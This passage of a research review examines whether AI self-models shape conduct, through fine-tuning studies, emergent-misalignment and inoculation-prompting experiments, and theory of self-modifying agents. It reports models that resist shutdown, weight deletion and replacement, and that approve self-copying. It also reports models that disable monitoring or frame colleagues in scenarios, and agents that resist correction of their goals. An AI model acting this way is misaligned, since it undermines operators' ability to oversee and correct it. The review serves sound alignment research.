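The system then made nine choices in each run. Each time, it had to switch off one of six pairs while doing as little damage as possible. Regret measures how bad a choice was, from 0 for the least harmful pair to 1 for the most harmful.

| How the system chose | Average regret | Choices involving backups | Choices involving components that need each other | Other choices |
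|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring its self-model | 0.383 | | | |
| By adding up remembered single effects | 0.286 | 0.329 | 0.522 | 0.006 |
| By using its self-model | 0.261 | 0.012 | 0.561 | 0.211 |

Using the self-model was clearly better than ignoring it. The records, the model and its predictions were the same in both cases, so only their use can explain the difference. But the self-model beat simple memory by only 0.025, which could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.075 in the self-model's favour to 0.030 against it.

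Choices based on the self-model were almost always good when backups were involved, while those based on memory were nearly perfect in ordinary cases, where adding up separate effects gives about the right answer. A system that used the better method for each type of choice would have had an average regret of about 0.18, but it would need a way to detect when its self-model was reliable. Neither method handled components that depend on each other. In an earlier experiment, the system had identified the direction of such interactions only 18% of the time, compared with 97% for backups.

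Tomaszewski also tried the approach on image classifiers that could duplicate some of their own parts to protect against damage. One version used a self-model to choose which parts to protect, and another chose only among repairs it had tried. With pictures of clothing, the self-model raised accuracy after damage by 0.55 percentage points. With a larger network and colour photographs, the gain over 82 runs was 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In that second test, dropout, an ordinary training method that randomly switches off units, did 4.4 points better than the self-model.

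How far any of this is *self*-knowledge is debatable. In the 24-component experiments, the self-model was a standard prediction program, separate from the network whose parts it described, and anyone with the same records could have fitted the same program. It can still count as a self-model, since self-models don't require privileged access, but it belongs to the network only because the designer connected the two. That connection also guaranteed that the self-model would influence the choices, so the experiment measured how useful that influence was.

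### A representation that outlasts its training

A self-representation might also remain in a network because the network's other functions depend on it. In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) trained a recurrent network of 192 units to predict a fluctuating signal. The network acted in bursts, and its actions changed one channel of the signal. A control version replaced these actions with random noise that had the same mean, variance and persistence.

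An additional training signal pushed both versions to represent whether they were currently acting. Accuracy reached 95.3% in the version that caused changes in its own signal and 91.9% in the control. Ye then withdrew the additional training signal, froze all the weights and ran both versions for another 5,000 steps. After that, accuracy was 94.9% in the first version and 53.9%, close to guessing, in the control. Ye concludes that a network keeps a self-representation only if it is causally useful for prediction.

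The difference is striking, but this conclusion is doubtful because the weights were frozen, and a network that has stopped learning can't discard a representation for being useless. The difference between the two versions must have come from their inputs and continuing activity. Ye notes that the current action remains visible in the signal the network observes, which helps to keep it readable. Whether the network acted recently is harder to read, since a past action leaves no such trace in the signal. Accuracy on a related measure of recent action fell from 80% to 70% when the additional training ended. A more direct test of usefulness would let learning continue without the additional signal and see which representations survived. Ye also reports most of the results from a single run.

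Another finding in the same work bears on the good-regulator argument. The network could allow for its own actions when predicting the signal, but a simple classifier reading its state detected recent action only 12.3% of the time, even after training that specifically encouraged the network to represent it. Adding a running average of the size of recent actions as an input raised this to 56.5%. But knowledge of the current action reduced prediction error by about as much with this input (80.7%) as without it (81.1%). So the network could deal with the effects of its actions without a readable record of having acted, and having one did little to improve its predictions.

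### From attention to dispositions

These designs isolate causes better than fine-tuning a language model does, but they are less informative about the direction of an effect. Piefke and colleagues moved the square at random, but did not put it in a chosen wrong place to see whether the window followed. Tomaszewski used his shuffled self-model to make predictions, but never to make choices.

The self-models also don't describe dispositions, which the professor's problem is about. The position of a window and the presence of an action are facts about the moment. The damage from losing two components is a fact about how the network is built, much like the limb structure that the four-legged robot models.

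A designer could build an agent with a removable model of its dispositions. For example, an agent that chooses among jobs could keep a separate table of how often it finishes short ones and long ones. An experimenter could then erase the table or swap its two entries. If the agent relies on the table, the swap should make it turn down short jobs it would have finished and accept long ones it won't finish. Comparing its earnings before and after the change would show how much it gained from an accurate self-model. Comparing it with an agent that only remembers its last few jobs would show how the self-model's benefit compares with that of simple memory.

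Such an experiment would still not show how an agent comes to have the table and consult it. Piefke and colleagues' agent came closest to learning this for itself, because it learned how to use the square, but the designers had supplied the square and started it in the right place. Language models have no part set aside for a self-model, and if ordinary training does produce one, it may be spread across weights that also have other functions.

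## Changing what a language model takes itself to be

Since researchers can't simply delete a language model's self-model, they have trained models to describe themselves differently, or trained them on text relevant to what they are like, and then checked whether their choices changed.

Suppose a model learns to answer that it *is* its weights, and later declines a proposal to delete them. It may decline because it believes that it is the weights and infers that deleting them would end it.

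Training may instead have selected a different character. According to the persona selection model, a network learns during pretraining to write as many characters, because its training text has many authors and speakers. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Later training can change which character the network writes as. A model that talks about its own weights may resemble a computer in a science fiction film, and such computers tend to object to being switched off. If training selected that kind of character, the change of character would cause both the self-description and the refusal.

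The answers may instead reflect wording carried over from the training text. If that text often put "parameters" near "you end", the model may give a negative answer to a question about deleting parameters even if it doesn't represent itself as anything.

| Explanation | Where choices should change | What else should change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Wherever the belief matters to the choice, however the question is worded | Only what follows from the belief |
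| Character | Wherever the model writes as that character | The character's other traits, including ones the training never mentioned |
| Wording | Where the prompt resembles the training text, even if it means the opposite | Very little |

More than one of these could be true, since a character may have beliefs about itself and reason from them.

### Five meanings of "I"

It is unclear what "I" refers to when a language model uses it. According to *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, *The Artificial Self* (2026) lists several candidates, including the running instance, the weights, the character, the model together with its tools, and the whole line of related models, and argues that the choice among them can change behaviour as much as a change of goals. Developers have not settled the question. OpenAI's published specification defines the assistant only as the participant the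 user interacts with. Anthropic's describes Claude as a character but leaves open how that character relates to the network that produces it.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* tested five self-conceptions on five openly available models, from OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google. In the weights version, "I" refers to the exact trained numbers, and the model ends when no copy of them exists. In the instance version, "I" refers to one running process and the text it is working on, and the model ends with that process even if someone saves and replays the text. In the family version, "I" refers to the line of related models, and the model ends when no member is left. In the goal version, "I" refers to the model's objective, and the model ends when no system has that objective any more. The preference version is the same, but with the model's stable preferences in place of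 its objective.

The researchers fine-tuned each version on 1,200 questions and answers about what the model is and when it ends. They used another language model to check that no answer expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement, so the training did not teach the models that they should mind ending.

In the main test, the model works for a service that checks records. A proposed update would replace its weights and delete every copy of the old ones. The old and new weights do the job equally well, and the operator leaves the decision to the model. Other proposals would end its running process, retire its model series, replace its goal or replace its preferences. The researchers put each proposal to each version 64 times.

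They report that each version was more likely than the untrained models to reject the change that would end it, by 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for instance, 27 for family, 8 for goal and 24 for preference. But the results they give for individual models don't average to these figures.

| What the change would end | Rejected by untrained models | By the version that identifies with it | By the other four versions |
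|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Running instance | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Model family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

Compared with the untrained models, rejections rose by about 18 points for weights, 32 for instance and 43 for family, stayed level for goals, and fell by 6 points for preferences. The published figures are much closer to the gaps between each version and the other four, which are about 47, 55, 24, 8 and 24 points, in the same order.

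That is arguably the better comparison, because all five versions had the same amount and kind of training and differed only in its content. But it changes what the result means, because training mostly made the models more compliant. Each version faced four changes that would not end it, and rejections fell in 14 of the 20 combinations of version and change. The preference versions mainly kept a resistance that the untrained models already had and that most of the other versions partly lost.

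The untrained baseline is also unreliable because OpenAI's model refused to answer most of these questions. It reached a decision on replacing its goal in only 9 of 64 trials. Excluding that model, the goal versions' rejections rose by about 16 points.

The effect was not always specific to the self-conception either. The instance versions rejected a new goal 85% of the time and the preference versions 76%, both more often than the goal versions did. The belief explanation can account for the instance versions, because they were trained on the claim that replacing the text they are working on would produce a different individual, and a goal may be part of that text. It is harder to explain why the instance and preference versions both rejected the retirement of their model series more than 70% of the time.

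In a second test, the models chose which three of six things to carry over to a new deployment. The weights versions put the exact weights first 90% of the time, compared with 5% for the untrained models. But the family versions put the archive of earlier models in their top three only 5% of the time. When the option was instead "the current model series", with its archive and planned successors, they put it in their top three 90% of the time, compared with 20% for the untrained models. The wording explanation predicts this difference, but so does the belief explanation, since a family can continue without its archive.

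### Copies and successors

Questions about copies distinguish between the explanations better. In one scenario, the operator would shut the model down, delete its parameters and give its work to another deployment, which was either identical or from an unrelated series with different weights, memories, goals and preferences. In another, the operator proposed to make an unneeded copy of the model.

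| Version | Says an identical copy is itself | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement | Approves a needless copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preference | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

Asking whether a copy is "you" mostly tests memory, because the training answers covered that question. The replacement question is more demanding. The weights versions usually accepted the identical replacement and rejected the unrelated one. Both forms of the question mention deleting the model's parameters, so that phrase alone does not explain why these versions rejected the unrelated replacement. The instance versions, which end at shutdown either way, rejected both.

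This is good evidence for the belief explanation, because the same self-conception led the model to consent in one case and refuse in the other, as its content implies. But the inference is short, and the training supplied most of it, including the statement that anything with the same weights "is you".

The results fit a single self-protective character less well, because such a character would presumably resist shutdown no matter who took over its work. *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026) found a pattern more like a change of character. Models trained to claim that they were conscious also changed their preferences about shutdown, monitoring, memory and autonomy, and many of the new preferences don't follow from being conscious.

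Approval of self-copying rose on average, but not in every model. It rose in four of the five, while in Google's model it fell from 69% before training to at most 12% afterwards. Training also increased the models' willingness to copy *unrelated* systems, from 0% to between 13% and 29%. No self-conception implies a willingness to copy unrelated systems, so some of the rise in self-copying probably comes from fine-tuning in general.

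The researchers also asked the models to configure a successor. The untrained models nearly always chose one that saw itself as a separate individual and took instructions from the operator. In 43% to 48% of cases, the family, goal and preference versions chose one that saw itself as their continuation. The paper describes this choice as going against the operator's instruction, but the scenario lets the model choose.

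When a version could raise the share of one self-conception in its successor's training data, it chose its own between 67% and 88% of the time. Even the instance versions, whose running process no successor could continue, did so in 69% of responses. The paper's interpretation of the overall pattern is that the model was trying to continue itself. But the model may simply have chosen the definition it had learned as correct. The options also described the self-conceptions in terms close to those of the training text, so the model may have been choosing familiar wording.

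Another comparison counts against the self-continuation reading. Researchers asked three of the models to configure a successor for an *unrelated* system, and the trained versions made almost the same choices as they had for their own successors. For example, the goal version of OpenAI's model kept the current goal 94% of the time for its own successor and 96% of the time for the other system's. A general tendency to leave things as they are would explain both results.

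The study trained each version only once, so it can't show how much the results would vary with another random starting point. All the results come from forced choices in hypothetical cases, and no model could actually delete, copy or train anything.

### When narrow training spreads

Other researchers have studied unintended changes of character. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. This effect is called emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what developers and users want.

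The training data doesn't have to be harmful. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced the effect by training models to express unusual tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Similar training on popular tastes did not produce it. The character explanation fits this result fairly well, since a fictional character with perverse tastes may be perverse in other ways. An explanation based on the model's beliefs about itself fits less well, because it is hard to see which belief would connect liking recorder solos with giving bad medical advice.

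In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether changing a model's ability to recognise itself would change how far misalignment spreads after harmful training. They tested GPT-4.1, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Seed. Before that training, each model gave only one or two kinds of answer when asked "Who are you?" 100 times. Afterwards, most of the models gave many different answers and often failed to name their developer. In nearly every case, the models' ability to recognise their own writing also fell to about chance.

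The main intervention was self-recognition training. In each of 2,000 examples, the model saw a news article and two summaries, one it had written and one by an older version of Claude, and had to identify its own. Three controls of the same size instead trained the model on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge. The researchers then averaged four measures of misalignment: false answers to factual questions, harmful answers to open questions, and willingness to disable monitoring or to frame a colleague in imagined scenarios.

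Training on unpopular tastes raised GPT-4.1's average from 0.03 to 0.49. Self-recognition training brought it down to between 0.05 and 0.08, but so did all three controls. On Qwen, self-recognition training was the least effective of the four kinds of training. Restoring a model's behaviour therefore doesn't seem to require teaching it anything about itself.

A further test on Qwen suggests a more mundane explanation, that recovering a damaged skill may matter more than which skill it is. Practice at counting words reduced misalignment after two kinds of harmful training that had made the model worse at counting. It had no effect after training on bad medical advice, which had made the model better at counting.

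Self-recognition training worked better when it came before the harmful training. On GPT-4.1, it was the only one of the four that lowered every measure of misalignment. On Qwen, prior training on correct medical or financial advice worsened the later effects of risky financial advice, while self-recognition training never made anything substantially worse. On Seed, however, correct medical advice protected better against risky financial advice than self-recognition training did.

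Tagade and colleagues also trained models on the same pairs of summaries with random labels, so that the models learned to guess which summary was theirs. This increased misalignment in Qwen and Seed compared with harmful training alone, whether it came before or after the harmful training. OpenAI's safety checks rejected the GPT-4.1 models that had this training, so their misalignment was not measured. The researchers would also need to try random labels on an unrelated task, because learning to answer at random might itself damage a model.

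In another experiment, Tagade and colleagues changed self-descriptions more directly. They collected the misaligned GPT-4.1's statements about itself and trained the original GPT-4.1 on them. The original became slightly more misaligned than the model that had produced the statements. Training on statements from a normal GPT-4.1 had no such effect.

The bad self-descriptions seem to have produced the bad conduct, but so could subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from text that has nothing to do with those traits. Showing that the content of the self-descriptions mattered would require comparing their effects with those of the misaligned model's answers on other subjects.

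Tagade and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is the breakdown of a good character rather than the adoption of a coherent bad one. The scattered answers to "Who are you?" support this conclusion, but the random-label experiment supports it less than it seems to. Being able to recognise one's own summaries also falls far short of having a model of one's conduct, just as a professor could recognise his own prose style without knowing that he never finishes reviews.

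### Reading about well-behaved machines

The character explanation implies that the characters available to a model depend on its pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus many invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and film summaries, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's invented documents showed AI systems behaving well in difficult situations, and the other's showed them behaving badly. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands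 of scenarios with one good and one bad option. For example, a model designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' stated goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals.

| What the model read | Bad choices on scenarios the documents covered | Bad choices on other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
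| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The middle column alone would be weak evidence, because the researchers wrote an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind for every scenario it covers, and a model could score well by remembering similar stories. The fall from 40% to 6% on the other scenarios rules out the narrowest form of the wording explanation. But a single language model wrote all the scenarios, in the same format and about similar dangers, so the tested model may still have learned to recognise the kind of option that well-behaved machines choose in stories.

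The added documents did not describe this particular model either. They could affect its choices through a self-model only if the model applied "AI systems behave well" to itself, as the professor might apply a belief about academics. The same results would appear if the word "AI" in the prompt led the model to play a better-behaved character.

The effect of good examples persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. Performance on standard tests fell by 2 to 4 points on average.

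The effect of bad examples did not persist through post-training in the same way. After identical post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than the one that had read ordinary text. If models simply copied the behaviour they had read about, it should have made more. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to correct. They also found that reading about well-behaved AI did not protect models against emergent misalignment, so any character it produced was not very stable.

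Pretraining runs were expensive, so the researchers couldn't repeat them to measure chance variation. Each test was a single choice between two options, and the models weren't capable enough for more realistic tests.

### Accounting for the behaviour in advance

If bad training data makes a model write as a bad character, it might help to supply another explanation for the data. Inoculation prompting does this by adding an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leaving the instruction out after training.

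Tan and colleagues first tested the method on harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in all capitals, which normally teaches a model to do both. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English once that instruction was removed, but still often used capitals. The instruction already led the model to answer in Spanish, so training did less to make Spanish its default.

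They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the one about unpopular tastes. This nearly eliminated the broader misalignment, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

The meaning of the instruction mattered. On insecure code, a prompt telling the model that its code often contained subtle errors worked. A very similar prompt saying only that users often ask for code did not work, and neither did a meaningless string of characters, so it is unlikely that just any extra text would have worked.

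Another experiment shows that the instruction doesn't have to name the behaviour. Tan and colleagues first taught a smaller Qwen model to use capitals when the prompt said "You are Alice" and Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with "You are Bob" in front. This reduced the spread of Spanish about as much as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Bob" doesn't mention Spanish, so the effect must have come from what the model had learned about Bob. This favours the character explanation, although the effect was weaker in the corresponding experiment with Alice.

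### The behaviour returns

Inoculation prompting changes when a model behaves badly more than whether it can. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against the effects of training on insecure code, then tested it with various prompts. The inoculated models behaved well with no prompt but gave some misaligned answers when prompted to be truth-seeking. Models that had not been fine-tuned, or had been trained on secure code, did not give misaligned answers to that prompt.

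In their most striking example, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 answers all used an unusual format. After training, the model sometimes gave its name as Hitler when a question asked for that format. None of the 90 answers needed to state the name, so the model had apparently inferred the character from his tastes and history.

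The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Models trained without this instruction had called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers. Most of the models trained with it rarely or never did so when tested without the instruction, but did so nearly every time when tested with it.

The models also called themselves Hitler fairly often when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A model that reasoned from the meaning of this prompt would do the opposite, so the result favours the wording explanation. But a whole character returned, including its name, so it seems that a few familiar words can act as a cue for selecting a character. The effect varied widely between training runs. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. A different inoculation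 prompt suppressed the character in every run unless the test prompt closely resembled that inoculation prompt.

Dubiński and colleagues found that similar cues could bring out misalignment after other remedies. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions, but 25% of the time when a prompt asked it to format its answer like code. GPT-4.1's recovery in the self-recognition experiments may therefore be incomplete, since a model that rarely gives misaligned answers to ordinary questions may still give them under other prompts.

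Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tried to predict which prompts bring misaligned answers back. A small Qwen model they had inoculated gave such answers 1.2% of the time with no prompt and 48.1% of the time with the original instruction. For many other prompts, they compared the model's activations just before it answered with its average activations on the inoculated training examples.

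Similarity of activations predicted the return of misalignment better than similarity of the prompts' text. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the prompts in the same order, was 0.89 for activations and 0.67 for text. In a larger Qwen model, it was 0.77 for activations and 0.51 for text. In a separate experiment on writing in capitals, the correlation was about 0.9 for activations in both models, while text similarity was slightly negatively correlated with the behaviour.

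Similar wording alone therefore doesn't explain the behaviour's return. But activations just before an answer may already reflect the coming answer. In the experiment on capitals, the researchers used activations near the network's output, where two prompts that both lead to capitals would naturally have similar activations. Kwon and colleagues note that their evidence is only correlational. To show that the internal state brings the behaviour back, researchers would have to change that state without changing the prompt.

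### How well the studies isolate a self-model

Set against the four requirements for showing that a self-model causes conduct, the interventions compare as follows.

| What the researchers changed | Only the self-model? | Predicted direction? | Specific to the content? | Visible without a self-report? | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What "I" refers to | No, but the five versions had matching training | Mostly | Clearest for weights and instance, not for goals | Partly: choices, but all about the model or its successor | Belief for replacement by copies, unclear for successors |
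| Ability to recognise its own writing | No | Yes | More for prevention than for recovery | Yes, in answers and imagined scenarios | Character, weakly |
| Pretraining text about AI | No | Yes for good examples, not for bad ones after post-training | Partly: good and bad examples had different effects | Yes, in imagined scenarios | Character, perhaps with some wording |
| Instruction during harmful training | No | Yes | Yes, though opposite prompts can undo it | Yes | Character, with wording as a cue |

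The study of what "I" refers to comes closest to changing only a self-model, but it changed what the model takes itself to be, not its beliefs about how it tends to act. The other interventions bear more directly on conduct, but none separates the model's view of itself from everything else it learned from the same training.

Even a model's answer to "Who are you?" can depend on the format of the question. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 still gave consistent and mostly correct answers in ordinary conversation. But when Tagade and colleagues asked it to answer as a Python string, the format of much of its training data, it no longer described itself coherently. An experimenter who asked only in plain English would have concluded that its identity was intact.

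## Using a self-model to correct one's own tendencies

An agent that knows how it tends to act might use that knowledge to act better. In reflective self-correction, an agent compares its own tendencies with a standard and changes them where they fall short. The full cycle has five steps:

1. The agent has a standard for how it should act.
2. It uses its self-model to predict how it will act.
3. It finds a mismatch between the prediction and the standard.
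4. It changes itself or its situation so that it will act differently.
5. It revises its self-model to fit the change.

Suppose the professor rereads a review, notices that he has misspelt the author's name, and fixes it. He has corrected one piece of work, but he may well misspell the next author's name too. If he notices that he misspells names in most of his reviews and starts checking each one against the book's cover, he has corrected a disposition. He could fix the single error by comparing the page with the cover, but to change the habit he also had to know what he usually does. The editor might also spot the habit and tell him to check the names. She has done the predicting and comparing for him, and he only has to accept the correction. An agent could be good at fixing single errors, correcting its own habits or accepting correction from others, and bad at the other two.

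### The reviewer corrects himself

Suppose the professor's standard is to finish at least nine in ten of the reviews he accepts. According to his records, he finishes 95% of the reviews due within a week and only 5% of the rest. His ten-bit rule, that he finishes when the deadline is short, is enough for him to see the mismatch.

He could decline every review with a long deadline. This would meet the standard but leave his disposition as it was. He could also ask for a shorter deadline, which would work if short deadlines make him finish. But perhaps editors set short deadlines only for short books, and he finishes those because they are short. His rule would then predict his record equally well, but he would still fail to review a long book due on Friday. He can predict his tendency from a reliable pattern, but to correct it he needs to know what causes it.

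A third option is to bind himself in advance. Suppose he gives a colleague a deposit worth 3 points and asks her to keep it if he doesn't finish. As before, a finished review is worth 10 points, an unfinished one loses 5, and declining is worth 0. If p is his chance of finishing, accepting with the deposit is worth 10p − 8(1 − p) = 18p − 8, which is better than declining only if p is above about 44%. If the deposit raises p from 5% to 70%, accepting is worth 4.6 points, compared with −4.25 without the deposit.

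The deposit only makes sense to someone who expects to fail without it. A professor who wrongly thinks he will finish 95% of the time sees the deposit as a small expected loss and doesn't offer it.

If the deposit works, he has to revise his self-model carefully. "I leave long reviews unfinished" is no longer true when he has a deposit at stake, but it may still be true otherwise. If he drops that description entirely because he has finished seven of the last ten reviews, he may stop leaving deposits and go back to finishing one in twenty.

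### Where the cycle breaks

The cycle can fail at any step. The self-model may not show the fault. Language models tend to describe themselves more favourably than they describe AI agents in general, so some might find nothing to correct.

An agent may also describe a fault of its own without correcting it. *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) simulated 25 agents that needed water to survive on a small grid, all using the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent had a written profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. It could rewrite the profile after gathering enough important memories, but a copy of the original stayed fixed.

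Over nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles, and 27 of these concerned self-deception. One agent wrote "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Another, Hale, revised its profile five times in one run and came to describe itself as "capable of self-deception", but never completed a trade. Ng and colleagues stress that they measured changes in self-description, which don't show that conduct changed. Their prompt also asked the agents to compare their original and current profiles, which may have encouraged such admissions.

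*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's self-description from the goals, policies and plans that directly constrain its behaviour. An agent could therefore add "I never recommend speculative assets" to its self-description while its current plan still included recommending one.

Even a successful change can make the self-model out of date, as happened when researchers trained models to predict their own behaviour and the training altered that behaviour.

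Finally, an agent can remove a mismatch by changing the standard. The professor might decide that finishing half of his reviews is good enough. This could be sensible if nine in ten was never realistic, or it could be an excuse. The agents in the grid kept their values and personality in the same editable profile, so they could have closed a gap between the two by rewriting either one. An observer can at least compare the profile with the fixed copy of the original to see which one an agent changed.

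### Agents that can rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that a rational agent that can rewrite itself at will may or may not keep its standard, depending on how it values the future. In the paper's model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other chooses the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. The utility function is the agent's standard, and it scores what has happened so far from 0 to 1. The agent adds up the scores it expects, discounting each later step by a factor γ.

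They compare three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Policy it expects to follow later | Utility function it uses to judge the future | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Either its present one or its later one | The one it will have by then | Rewrites its utility function to give everything the top score |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Is indifferent to rewriting itself, so may do so by accident |
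| Realistic | The one it will have by then | Its present one | Makes only harmless changes |

The realistic agent values an action a after a history h as

$$Q_t(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h')+\gamma V_t^{\pi'}(h')\big]$$

where h′ is the history after the action and its result, u_t is the agent's present utility function, π′ is the policy that the action installs, and V_t is the value of following π′ from then on, judged by u_t.

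Suppose somebody offers the professor a pill that would make him perfectly content whatever he did. He discounts future scores by a factor of 0.9 per month, so a score of s every month is worth 10s in total. Without the pill he would keep writing reviews and score 0.6 a month, which is worth 6. With it he would do nothing, which scores 0.1 a month by his present standard but 1 by the standard the pill would give him. A hedonistic professor uses the pill's standard, so he compares 10 with 6 and takes it. A realistic one uses his present standard, so he compares 1 with 6 and refuses. An ignorant one assumes that he will go on writing reviews either way, so both options are worth 6 to him and he might take the pill because he is indifferent.

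The realistic professor needs a self-model that covers his future self. The ignorant professor makes the same mistake as AIXI in the radioactive rooms.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs will also act optimally, as judged by its original utility function. The theorem covers all optimal policies, whereas Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one never modifies itself. The guarantee holds only in situations the agent actually reaches. It also assumes that the agent knows the consequences of every self-modification, and that neither its beliefs about the world nor its utility function depends directly on which modifications it has made.

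A perfectly rational agent has no bad tendencies to correct, so the theorem shows only that the power to rewrite itself needn't make such an agent worse. A realistic agent would also be hard for others to correct. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it would resist their attempts to replace that function, because the replacement would score badly by the current one. It might also rewrite itself to stop learning new values or to stop exploring.

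### How small errors can grow

Real agents don't choose perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) found that an agent whose initial choices fall short of the best possible total by at most a small amount ε can end up far short of it by modifying itself.

1. Seen from the start, a loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ, because the agent discounts the future.
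2. The agent's total loss, seen from the start, is at most ε.
3. So γ^(t−1) × δ is at most ε, which means that δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1).

No loss can be greater than 1/(1 − γ), the most that any agent could gain. The expected loss at step t is therefore at most

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the greatest possible value is 10. The agent can lose at most 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 it may have lost everything. If each step is a month, the professor could arrange today to abandon all his standards in five and a half years, and he would count this as a loss of less than 0.01.

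This is a worst case, but Tětek and colleagues construct an agent whose loss is within a factor of γ of the limit. The loss is still tiny when seen from the start, so someone who really cares as little about the distant future as the discount factor implies has no reason to mind. But designers may have added discounting only to make planning manageable, and the agent's later behaviour will still affect people.

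Errors of knowledge, by contrast, cause losses that don't grow with time. Suppose an agent always makes the best choice according to its beliefs, but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step. It loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers. If its predictions of what it will observe next are wrong by up to 0.01 instead, it loses at most about 1.65. Both limits are much larger than 0.01, but the losses stay within them because the agent never installs a policy that looks worse according to its nearly correct knowledge.

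The analysis assumes that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that no human can correct it. Tětek and colleagues also ask whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to rewrite itself. In their model this knowledge wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent could make the same errors when reasoning about it. They suggest studying agents that can reason about their own limits more precisely than about the rest of the world. A compressed self-model might make this possible, since a rule such as "I underrate harms that are years away" is short and easy to apply. It is an open question whether such a rule would slow the deterioration.

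### Language models that revise their answers

Most experiments on self-correction in language models concern single answers. The model answers a question, then is shown its answer again and asked to reconsider it. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) distinguishes feedback that the model generates itself from feedback from outside sources, such as search results, software tools and external scores. Outside feedback can make errors much easier to find, but the resulting improvement doesn't show that the model could have noticed the errors itself.

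In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that language models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues note in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) that some earlier successes had depended on feedback based on the correct answers. They tested newer models without outside feedback and found that the benefit of self-correction depended heavily on the task.

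One task was to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Another was to answer difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions.

| Model | Formula, first answer | Formula, revised | Multiple choice, first answer | Multiple choice, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 27.8% | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 35.0% | 34.5% |
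| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 39.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 42.0% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 100% | 84.0% | 85.1% |

Revision turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases on the formulas, but in up to 13.25% on the multiple-choice questions. In the reasoning benchmark, revision helped most on the kinds of question whose answers were easy to check, though Stav and colleagues used other language models to judge how checkable each kind was. Revision can also become a habit. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue on about 99% of turns and scored slightly worse as a result.

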